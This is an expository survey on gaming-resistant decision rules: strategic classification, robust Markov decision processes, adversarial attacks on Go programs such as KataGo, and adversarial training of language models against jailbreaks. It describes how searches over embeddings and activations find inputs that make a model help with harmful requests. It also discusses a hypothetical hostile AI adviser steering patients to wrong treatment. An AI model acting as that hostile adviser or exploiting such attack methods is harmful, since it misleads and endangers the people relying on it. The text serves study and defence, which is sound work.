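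Both results assume that there are finitely many types, that each round's user is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that users respond as well as they can to the current policy. The designer also has to find out the types, but fraudsters have a strong incentive to hide theirs. The distribution may also change, because the share of fraudsters can depend on the policy.

### From spam filters to strategic classification

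Much of the theory of partly opposed users concerns classifiers that accept or reject people or messages. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) began with spammers, who had learned to get past filters by adding innocent words to their emails. Engineers had to repair the filters by hand each time. The paper models this as a game in which each change to an email costs the spammer something. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that will get an email past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered email is worth. A spammer won't change an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

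Dalvi and colleagues then worked out the best filter against such a spammer, and in their tests it could do far better than a standard one. They assumed that both sides know each other's costs and payoffs, and that only spammers alter their messages.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, extended the idea to ordinary people who want a favourable decision. In their example, a school notices that children with more books at home do better and starts to use the number of books in admissions. Parents can then buy books that nobody reads. They argued that zero-sum models fit such cases badly, because both sides gain when a good college admits a good student. They classed the 2004 spam model by Dalvi and colleagues as zero-sum, although that model has separate costs and payoffs for each side.

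In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a "Jury" publishes a classifier $f$ that gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A "Contestant" with features $x$ can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and chooses

$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_y\;\big[f(y)-c(x,y)\big]$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a contestant will take on any loss smaller than 2 to be accepted. The Jury wants to classify contestants correctly by their original features.

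The problem becomes much easier if the cost is separable, which roughly means that every set of features has a score and the cost of changing features is the new score minus the old one. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs as much as 50 books. The Jury can then publish a threshold score $s$. Everyone less than 2 below it will change their features to reach it, so the Jury in effect accepts everyone who started above $s-2$. To accept the people above some cut-off, it sets the threshold 2 higher. Hardt and colleagues showed that the Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal threshold from labelled examples. For general costs, they proved that coming close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

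They also tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what spammers lose by changing their reviews. The method beat a standard classifier even when this estimate was poor and there was little gaming. Mixtures of the two classifiers often gave a good balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

### A worked example

Suppose a college admits applicants by score. True scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and applicants with true scores above 0.5 are qualified. At every level of ability, a share $s$ of applicants can inflate their score by 0.2, perhaps with paid coaching. The college has to choose an admission threshold $t$ between 0.5 and 0.7.

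Among applicants who cannot inflate their scores, the college wrongly rejects those between 0.5 and $t$. Among those who can, it admits everyone with a true score of at least $t-0.2$. Some of them are unqualified, and their true scores lie in a band of width $0.7-t$ just below 0.5. The total error is therefore

$$(1-s)(t-0.5)+s(0.7-t)$$

Raising the threshold by 0.01 adds $0.01(1-s)$ to the wrongful rejections and subtracts $0.01s$ from the wrongful admissions, so it reduces the total error only if $s$ is greater than a half. A threshold of 0.7 would produce no errors if everyone inflated their scores, but it is the best choice only if more than half do. If 10% do, the error is 2% at a threshold of 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

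The threshold also determines who bears the errors. With 1,000 applicants, 30% of whom can inflate their scores, the results are:

| Threshold | Qualified applicants rejected | Unqualified applicants admitted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 140 | 0 | 140 |

With a threshold of 0.5, all the errors fall on the college, which admits 60 unqualified applicants. With a threshold of 0.7, they all fall on qualified applicants who could not or would not inflate their scores. Another 60 qualified applicants get in only because they inflated theirs. For example, an applicant with a true score of 0.65 who doesn't inflate it is rejected, while one with a true score of 0.55 gets in with coaching.

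The formula treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. If a wrongful admission instead does $k$ times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the threshold of 0.7 is best whenever $s$ exceeds $1/(1+k)$. With $k=9$, that cutoff is 10% of applicants. So a strict threshold can make sense when few people game the system, but only if a wrongful admission does much more harm than a wrongful rejection.

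### Social burden

Even the qualified applicants who get in may have to pay for coaching. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, include this cost in a measure they call social burden. It is the average of the lowest cost that each qualified person would have to pay to be accepted:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1}c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Big]$$

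Here $y=1$ means that the person is qualified. The measure includes people who decide not to pay.

In the college example, suppose everyone can raise their score at a price of 1 per whole point. Qualified applicants have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so the burden is $(t-0.5)^2$. The burden is 0 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.01 at 0.6 and 0.04 at 0.7, so raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 adds three times as much burden as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6.

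Milli and colleagues assume that everyone responds in their own best interest. They prove that an institution can then improve on the accuracy of the ordinary threshold only by increasing the social burden. Among the efficient thresholds, the one that is most accurate after people respond also imposes the greatest burden. They argue that institutions should often choose a threshold between the ordinary one and the most accurate one. A disaster relief agency, for instance, needs to stop false claims from using up its supplies, but the people who deserve help may find it very hard to prove their need.

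When fewer than half of applicants inflate their scores, as in the table above, there is no such trade-off, because raising the threshold makes the college's decisions less accurate and increases the burden on qualified applicants.

The burden may also fall unequally. If coaching costs one group twice as much as another and their scores are otherwise alike, the difference in burden between the groups is 0.01 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.04 at 0.7. The burden can also differ when costs are equal but qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. They calculated that raising the lending threshold would widen the gap in burden. They used real scores and repayment records but assumed the cost of raising a score.

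### Users who want the right answer

Some people change what they submit because they want the system to get the answer right. A shopper who rewords a search after seeing irrelevant results is helping both sides. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) had already allowed users to differ in which outcome they prefer. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, put these different aims into one model, in which a user chooses

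$$\arg\max_{x'}\;\big[\tilde u_h(x',z)-c(x,x')\big]$$

Here $z$ is information that only the user has, and $\tilde u_h$ is the gain the user expects from submitting $x'$ to classifier $h$. An adversarial user values a wrong prediction, a college applicant values a positive one whether or not it is right, and an aligned user values a correct one. All three may spend resources to change their input, so the change alone does not reveal which kind of user made it.

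Levanon and Rosenfeld define incentives as aligned if some classifier is at least as accurate on the inputs users changed as the best classifier would be on the originals. Users can still make mistakes, for example because they have only a noisy idea of the right answer. The system can do well if it uses what they know and corrects for their errors. It should also explain clearly how it works, so that users can make more helpful changes. It is less clear whether openness helps when users game the system.

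Partly aligned users may lack an easy way to show what they want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, considers a music service that recommends whatever keeps people listening. Someone who wants calm music for work but gets drawn into distracting songs has to refuse those songs for long enough to change what the service recommends. In Shirali's model, only users who plan far enough ahead find this worthwhile, but they don't need to plan nearly as far ahead if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click.

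In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) reverse the roles and calculate what is lost through distrust when a medical decision maker does not know whether an AI adviser wants to help or to cause harm. In their example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Each correct treatment is worth 1, each wrong one −1, and leaving a patient untreated 0. If the AI can use an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, the best possible average is 0.4. In the worst case, it directs treatment to the 60% who don't need it, for an average of −0.6. Giving the AI no information guarantees 0 but prevents any gain. When only a quarter of patients need treatment, the decision maker can limit the damage by giving the AI an attribute that singles out 1% of patients. A hostile AI can then cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients, but a helpful one can bring correct treatment to no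 more than that. A designer who limits what unidentified users can do faces much the same choice.

### When users settle on unhelpful answers

A policy can also fail because users respond to it in ways that give the designer no information. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) considers a decision maker who relies on reports from someone who wants the same thing whatever the facts. For the shop, this would be a customer who knows how badly the kettle is damaged but wants the largest refund however bad it is.

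Suppose the shop commits fully to a rule that sets a refund for each kind of report. Even if the rule has an equilibrium in which customers report truthfully, they could instead send uninformative reports, leaving the shop no better off than if it had never asked. Economists usually judge a rule by its best equilibrium, but Iakovlev's "worst-case implementation" uses the worst one, excluding equilibria in which everyone sends the same report. This worst case covers the ways one known kind of user might play the game, but not users with other aims.

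Iakovlev's solution is partial commitment. Suppose an automated system handles half of the claims, chosen at random. It pays a full refund (1) if the report is "serious" and nothing if the report is "minor". A human handles the other half and pays more the more likely serious damage seems, from 0 if certain that it is minor to 1 if certain that it is serious. Customers will use both reports only if they bring the same refund on average:

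$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\,a(\text{minor})=\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\,a(\text{serious})$$

where $a$ is the refund the human pays after each report. This requires $a(\text{minor})-a(\text{serious})=1$, so the human must pay in full after "minor" and nothing after "serious". That makes sense for the human only if customers with serious damage always report "minor" and the others always report "serious". The reports then reveal everything, although they mean the opposite of what they say.

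In this simple version, the automated half pays exactly the wrong customers, so the shop gets the information but uses it poorly. Iakovlev shows that, under fairly general conditions, the rule with the best guarantee also needs only two reports. It leaves most decisions to the automated system and has a human decide occasionally to keep the reports informative. If the customer has only two possible facts to report, the shop can guarantee as much as it would get in the best equilibrium under full commitment.

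The result gives designers a reason to keep some human discretion even when the automated system is more accurate. However, customers must know how often a human decides and how that person will interpret each report. The mechanism also cannot get rid of the equilibrium in which everyone sends the same report. The theory cannot show whether real customers would ever settle on the inverted code.

### When the designer does not know users' costs

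The main objection to these models is that designers rarely know what users want, what gaming costs them or how many will do it. Even a close estimate can lead to serious errors. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that for any two different cost functions in the class it studies, there is a population for which a classifier that is perfect under one does no better than chance under the other. A different classifier would make no errors under the true costs. The proof constructs this population to be as unfavourable as possible, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that small errors in estimating costs usually have such large effects.

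Designers can try to learn costs by changing the policy and watching how people respond, but Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld say this is often too slow, too expensive or unethical. A regulator, for instance, may have only one chance to set a rule. They suggest choosing an uncertainty set of plausible cost functions and minimising error under the worst one. Each cost function leads to a different distribution of altered inputs, so this is a form of DRO, except that the set of distributions changes with the classifier. Their algorithms efficiently find a nearly optimal solution for an approximate measure of error. In practice, the method limits how much the decision can depend on features that are easy to change.

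Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) instead handle a defender's uncertainty about an attacker's aims with a Bayesian game, which requires a probability for each possible aim.

Economists call the wider approach robust mechanism design, which means choosing rules that still work when the designer knows little about the participants. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) traces the approach to work by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris in 2005. Researchers have since applied it to auctions, contracts and markets, and the 2026 paper brings a related idea into strategic classification.

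If the college knows nothing about the share of applicants who inflate their scores, a threshold of 0.6 has the smallest worst-case error. The error there is 10% whatever the share, because every wrongful rejection the college avoids by lowering the threshold could be matched by a wrongful admission. A threshold of 0.7 could lead to an error of 20%. So even a designer who plans for the worst possible share should not assume that everyone is gaming the system.

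The college can do better with a rough upper limit on the share of applicants who inflate their scores, which it could get by auditing a random sample of applications. If it is sure that the share is at most 40%, a threshold of 0.5 minimizes the worst-case error, keeping it to at most 8%, so a strict threshold is unnecessary.

The limit may not last, because the policy can change the cost of gaming. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models this effect and cites evidence that lax oversight can make manipulation cheaper and more common. If the college keeps its threshold at 0.5 and coaching spreads from 30% to 60% of applicants, the error doubles from 6% to 12%, and 0.7 becomes the better threshold. The uncertainty set therefore has to include the costs and shares that the policy could cause.

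## Theory and experiment: learned policies in games and control

The models so far give the designer one decision per user. A refund assistant that asks for a photograph, checks the order and then makes an offer takes several decisions in a row, and each one affects the situation it faces next. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of that move, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to determine these probabilities. The designer wants the policy with the highest expected total reward,

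$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The value $v(s)$ of a state is the most that the designer can expect from that state onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

This turns a plan for the whole future into a series of one-step choices, because $v(s')$ already sums up everything that happens later. In the refund case, one state might be "the customer has sent a photograph", and the probabilities describe how customers react to each offer.

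### An adversary who picks the probabilities

The designer estimates these probabilities from data or a simulator, and users may not behave as estimated. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, set out a robust version of the model. An adversary picks $P$ from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ after the designer has committed to a policy, so the problem becomes

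$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;R(\pi,P)$$

If the adversary can choose separately for each state and action, from a set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$, the best policy follows from a robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

Specialists call this condition rectangularity. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a rectangular set as a Cartesian product of independent sets, one for each state and action. The adversary's choice in one state then does not affect its options in another.

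Rectangularity makes the problem solvable because the adversary's choice in one state does not limit its choices in others. The minimisation can therefore be done separately in each state, as a small robust problem that the theory of robust optimisation already covers. The designer can start with any guess at $v$, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. If two guesses differ by at most $d$, the results differ by at most $\gamma d$, since neither the maximum nor the minimum can widen the gap and the discount shrinks it. With $\gamma=0.9$, 66 rounds reduce the error by a factor of 1,000. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the general problem without rectangularity is strongly NP-hard even for convex sets, and no shrinking operator of this kind exists.

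A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately in each state but links its choices for the actions there. In a small example from Grand-Clément, an agent goes from a starting state to either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0, then returns to the start. The first action leads to the good state with probability $p$, and the second with probability $1-p$. If the adversary can choose any $p$, it can defeat a policy that always takes the same action, but an agent that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is. If the adversary can set the probabilities for the two actions separately, it can make both lead to the bad state, and the agent's guarantee falls from a half to zero.

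Under s-rectangularity, the best policy may have to be random. Grand-Clément warns that practitioners may find such a policy hard to accept, for instance when a system chooses treatments for patients.

### Why rectangular models make policies timid

Suppose an assistant must complete ten steps in a row, each of which fails 1% of the time, and one failure ruins the job. It succeeds with probability $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%. Now suppose that an opponent can interfere with one step and raise its chance of failure to 5%. The true worst case is

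$$0.95\times0.99^9\approx 86.8\%$$

A rectangular model cannot limit the worst case to one step, because it gives each step its own range of failure rates, from 1% to 5%. The robust Bellman equation uses the worst rate, 5%, at every step, so the probability that all ten steps succeed is $0.95^{10}$, or 59.9%.

The error can change the designer's decision. If the assistant could hand the job to a person who completes it 75% of the time, a designer using the rectangular model would always hand it over, because 75% is higher than the model's worst-case completion rate of 59.9%. Doing so lowers the completion rate by 11.8 percentage points in the true worst case and by 15.4 points when nobody interferes. The rectangular set is as cautious as the box uncertainty set in ordinary robust optimisation.

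In this example there is a simple remedy, which is to add the opponent's remaining budget to the state. Let $w_k(1)$ be the chance of finishing from step $k$ if the opponent can still interfere, and $w_k(0)$ the chance if it has already done so. Then

$$w_k(1)=\min\{0.95\,w_{k+1}(0),\;0.99\,w_{k+1}(1)\},\qquad w_k(0)=0.99\,w_{k+1}(0)$$

and working backwards from the last step gives 86.8%. The larger problem is rectangular again, at the cost of twice as many states. Grand-Clément's notes include this sort of uncertainty set among the special classes that are not rectangular, under the name "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice".

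Tracking the budget gets harder if the opponent can divide it finely among thousands of states, or if the agent cannot tell how much is left. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example of such a shared budget, a limit on the total distance from the estimated probabilities. The paper describes the sets of probabilities allowed by such budgets as worth solving because they are narrower and so less conservative, but the search for the worst case depends on how far the set is from rectangular.

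Whether 59.9% is too pessimistic depends on the opponent. If a fraudster has found a trick that works at every step, they can worsen all ten steps, and the rectangular answer is right.

### Training against a learned opponent

A conversation has too many possible states to list, so designers train a neural network to act as the policy. They can also train a second network as the adversary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots to move while an adversary pushed them. The adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's, and the researchers alternated between training the two networks. The resulting policies performed better under changes in mass and friction than policies trained without an adversary.

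The opponent replaces the minimum in the robust Bellman equation but is not guaranteed to find it, so a different opponent may still beat the policy.

Training can also become unstable, because each network keeps changing the problem the other is solving. One common remedy is to limit how sharply the policy's action can change when the observed state changes a little. The usual limit is $\|J(s)\|\le\kappa$ in every state, where $J(s)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the state and $\kappa$ is a constant. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, argue that this limit especially harms the performance of agents, which have to react to what others do. The "price of robustness" is the difference between the lowest ordinary loss with this limit and without it.

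Mumcu and Yilmaz propose applying the limit only in the directions $u_t$ that the simulated attacker takes as it searches for a damaging change, so that $\|J(s)u_t\|\le\kappa$. They prove that the best policy under this narrower limit does at least as well in ordinary conditions as the best policy under the general limit, because every policy that meets the general limit also meets the narrower one. Training may not find that best policy, however. To prove that the narrower limit can allow more policies, they construct one that reacts more strongly than $\kappa$ in directions the simulated attacker does not take, and a real attacker might try those directions. The attacks in their model are shifts in a numerical state, such as a jump in demand from other agents, not messages written to mislead a chatbot.

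Opponents can also revise programs instead of network weights. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents rewrote attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight generations. Five attackers faced one shared defender in each generation. In the fifth and sixth generations of the humanoid study, the attackers targeted the new defence itself. Some defences adapted successfully and others kept failing. The humanoid study also ran each attack on the undefended robot and did not score attacks that failed to disrupt it, because surviving them is no evidence that a defence works. Each study consisted of a single run, so another run might have gone differently.

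### Minimax regret as a remedy

An opponent whose only reward is the agent's failure can make the task impossible. The agent then fails whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. Minimax regret avoids this, because no policy has any regret in a task that nobody could do. Suppose a refund assistant trains on three simulated customers, with these invented scores:

| Customer | Current policy | Best possible policy | Regret |
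|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible to satisfy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difficult but reasonable | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Easy | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |

A maximin opponent sends a customer no policy could satisfy, because the current policy scores lowest there. If the opponent instead maximises regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the current policy's score, it sends a difficult customer whom a better policy could satisfy, and the current policy can learn the most from that customer.

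The designer rarely knows the best possible score. Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues worked around this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) with a method called PAIRED. It trains the agent the designer cares about, called the protagonist, alongside a second agent, called the antagonist, on the same tasks. A third network builds the tasks and receives the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's as its reward, so it gains from tasks that the antagonist can do and the protagonist cannot yet do. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three reach an equilibrium, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy. In their maze experiments, agents trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or against a maximin opponent.

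The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If both agents fail a solvable task, the measured regret is zero and the builder has no incentive to set that task again.

Some regret is also unavoidable when users look alike. Suppose two users send the same message, and an answer is worth 1 if it goes to the first and −1 if it goes to the second, while a refusal is worth 0. If the system answers with probability $q$, its regret is $1-q$ with the first user and $q$ with the second, so no policy can bring the larger of the two below 0.5. A policy can then have regret of up to 0.5 on every other request and still be optimal under minimax regret, even where 0.05 would be easy to achieve. An opponent that maximises regret will also keep returning to this pair, even when its regret can't be reduced further. Iancu and Trichakis's solution for ties in robust optimisation would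 help here too. It would select, among the policies with the smallest worst-case regret, the one that does best on everything else.

Later work extended these curricula to games with other players. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which selects an environment and an opponent together, since an opponent that is easy to beat in one environment may be hard to beat in another. It also describes MADRID, which searches, without training an attacker, for situations where a trained agent plays badly. A designer could use MAESTRO to train an agent and MADRID to test it.

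### Learned opponents in Go

The most thorough tests of a strong policy against trained opponents come from the board game Go. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human in even games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses these to look ahead, with each step of the search called a "visit". KataGo learned by playing against itself, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit.

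In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether real self-play had that effect. They trained an attacker in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it, and it used KataGo's network to predict replies. At first it lost nearly every game, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

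The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A new attacker, trained against the repaired program, lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker beat the original program in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, when a move can take more than an hour on good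 home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. A designer who judged opponents by their general skill would have dismissed it as harmless. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

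### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win at modest amounts of search. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new networks, it could win again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns to train for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They suspected that a network built on local patches might have trouble with large rings. The table gives the results of attackers trained or fine-tuned against each version:

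| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
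| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Win rates depend on the attacker as well as the defence. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the experiments, reports that the attacker that beat the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. A different attacker won 56% at the same setting against the May 2024 network, which had trained on more attack positions. A low win rate may only reflect a poor attacker, so these results don't show that the later network is weaker.

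All the attackers in the table captured rings. The rings' inner shapes and sizes varied. People found the variants about equally easy to defend against, but the defended networks had to learn to counter each one almost from scratch. The developers' defence also did not prevent a new kind of attack. One attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rules then stopped it from taking one back.

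The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the final defender beat every earlier attacker. A new attacker, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defender, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that generating varied attacks with less computing might eventually make the defence complete. They also suggest training against a population of different strategies, or updating the defender while people are attacking it.

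Go should have been an easy game in which to make a program robust. Players have a limited choice of legal moves, and a program that learns to defend its ring-shaped groups of stones plays no worse in ordinary games, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues found need not arise.

### Work since the Go experiments

KataGo's developers continued to train it on known blind spots through 2025, according to its *Extra Networks* page. In August 2026 the project started using transformer networks for self-play. According to the KataGo training site, they are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. There seems to be no published test of the new networks against ring attacks. The 78% in the table is a reason not to assume that the new architecture has solved the problem, although the transformer tested there was a much weaker player.

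In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he had a two-stone head start. He had studied the program for months, but The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes calm play for territory in the deciding game and mentions no trick. Shin said that KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" even when it is behind. A program trained against an equal opponent may evaluate every gamble as if it will meet the best reply, and so may pass up gambles that would often work against a human. That would be a disadvantage of worst-case play against a fallible opponent, but the evidence for it is one player's impression of three games.

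Learned policies in other games have similar weaknesses. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied opponents that remove some of an agent's legal actions at chosen moments. Agents trained by self-play did badly under this attack with all five learning algorithms and in all seven environments, most of which were small. They did not recover with further training. In versions of Leduc, a simplified form of poker, the targeted attack was 2.2 times as effective as removing actions at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. The nearest equivalent for a refund assistant would be a user who could make its order lookup fail just when it needed to check a claim. Few users have that power, so a designer would first have to decide whether to include it in the uncertainty set.

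### From Go opponents to users

Like the Go researchers, an attacker can often practise against a deployed system until something works, provided the system's policy is fixed and the attacker can run a copy or send it unlimited queries. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it heavily, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Years of ordinary use are therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand someone searching for a fault.

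Finding the ring attack took 2,223 days of computing on a single high-end graphics processor, but people could then copy it by hand. The attacking program, trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and human players have used ring attacks to beat both. The difficulty of discovering an attack may therefore protect a company that offers a chatbot only until somebody publishes it. A private model may also share weaknesses with an open model.

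The comparison is also weak in other ways. Go is a zero-sum game, so a designer can learn little from it about partly opposed users such as the customer with the scratched kettle. Go also has no equivalent of an honest customer. A program that defends too carefully against rings might lose a few points, but a shop that treats every claim as fraud drives away its honest customers. Finally, the experiments measure what happens when someone attacks, so a designer can't use them to estimate how many users will try.

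A 4% success rate is a failure for an attacker playing Go, but it is enough for a fraudster who can keep trying. A shop, though, can notice repeated attempts, close the account and change the policy, while the copies of KataGo in these experiments were fixed and could not respond to repeated attacks.

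## Training experiments: language models trained against an attacker

In the Go experiments, a program that had trained against one attacker could still lose to the next. Researchers train language models against attackers too, with harmful requests in place of board positions. They start from an objective that Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out for image classifiers in 2018:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

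$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change $\delta$ within an uncertainty set $\Delta$, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the loss that this change causes. The objective takes the worst case only over changes to each example, then averages the resulting losses over the distribution $q$.

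An attacked photograph of a dog should still get the label "dog". A language model has no single correct answer to protect, and a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent) can take countless forms. The requirement therefore applies to the reply. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, use an objective equivalent to

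$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\;P_\theta(\text{help with }x\mid x')\Big]$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $A(x)$ contains every prompt an attacker can make from it, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model's reply to the prompt $x'$ helps with the original request.

A model that refuses every message reduces this objective to zero, just as refusing everyone was the maximin choice in the answering-service example. Researchers therefore usually add a second term that rewards the model for responding to ordinary requests as it did before this training.

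### Searching and updating

The inner search can work on the text of a prompt, but this is slow, because every candidate has to go through the model. A faster search changes the prompt's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model uses to represent tokens (words or pieces of words). The gradient shows which small changes to these numbers make a harmful reply more likely. Continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, follows the gradient for a few steps, and the resulting embeddings may not correspond to any text a person could type.

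Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches over activations, the numbers a model computes in its inner layers. Because these layers represent ideas more abstractly, one change there may stand for many wordings. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) changed the embeddings and the activations at four layers of Qwen3-8B, an open model. Each round of training had 16 search steps followed by 4 updates to the model.

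For the outer update, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use a harmful reply $y$ and a safe refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\,|\,x+\delta)$$

The search raises this loss by making the harmful reply more likely and the refusal less likely, and the update then lowers the loss. A second term penalizes KL divergence between the original and updated models on ordinary prompts, which discourages changes that would affect other users.

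Hu and colleagues set the radius of $\Delta$ too high to have any practical effect, so only the number of search steps limited the attack (20 for one model and 40 for the other). This leaves fewer settings to tune, but the uncertainty set is then whatever the search reaches in those steps, which nobody can describe in advance.

### Prompts missing from the training data

A model that resists a carefully optimised attack may still answer the same harmful request in the past tense or in another language. Hu and colleagues explain this by dividing the error of adversarial training into two parts. One part comes from poor local search, when training fails to find the worst change near a prompt. The other comes from poor coverage, when the training set contains nothing like the prompts people send. Earlier methods worked mainly on local search, but a better search around one English sentence does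 little to protect against prompts far from it.

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), addresses both. Most language models write from left to right, so they can reply to a given prompt but cannot easily work backwards from a reply to a prompt. DAT uses a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and replies together. This lets researchers start with a harmful reply and sample prompts that would plausibly come before it.

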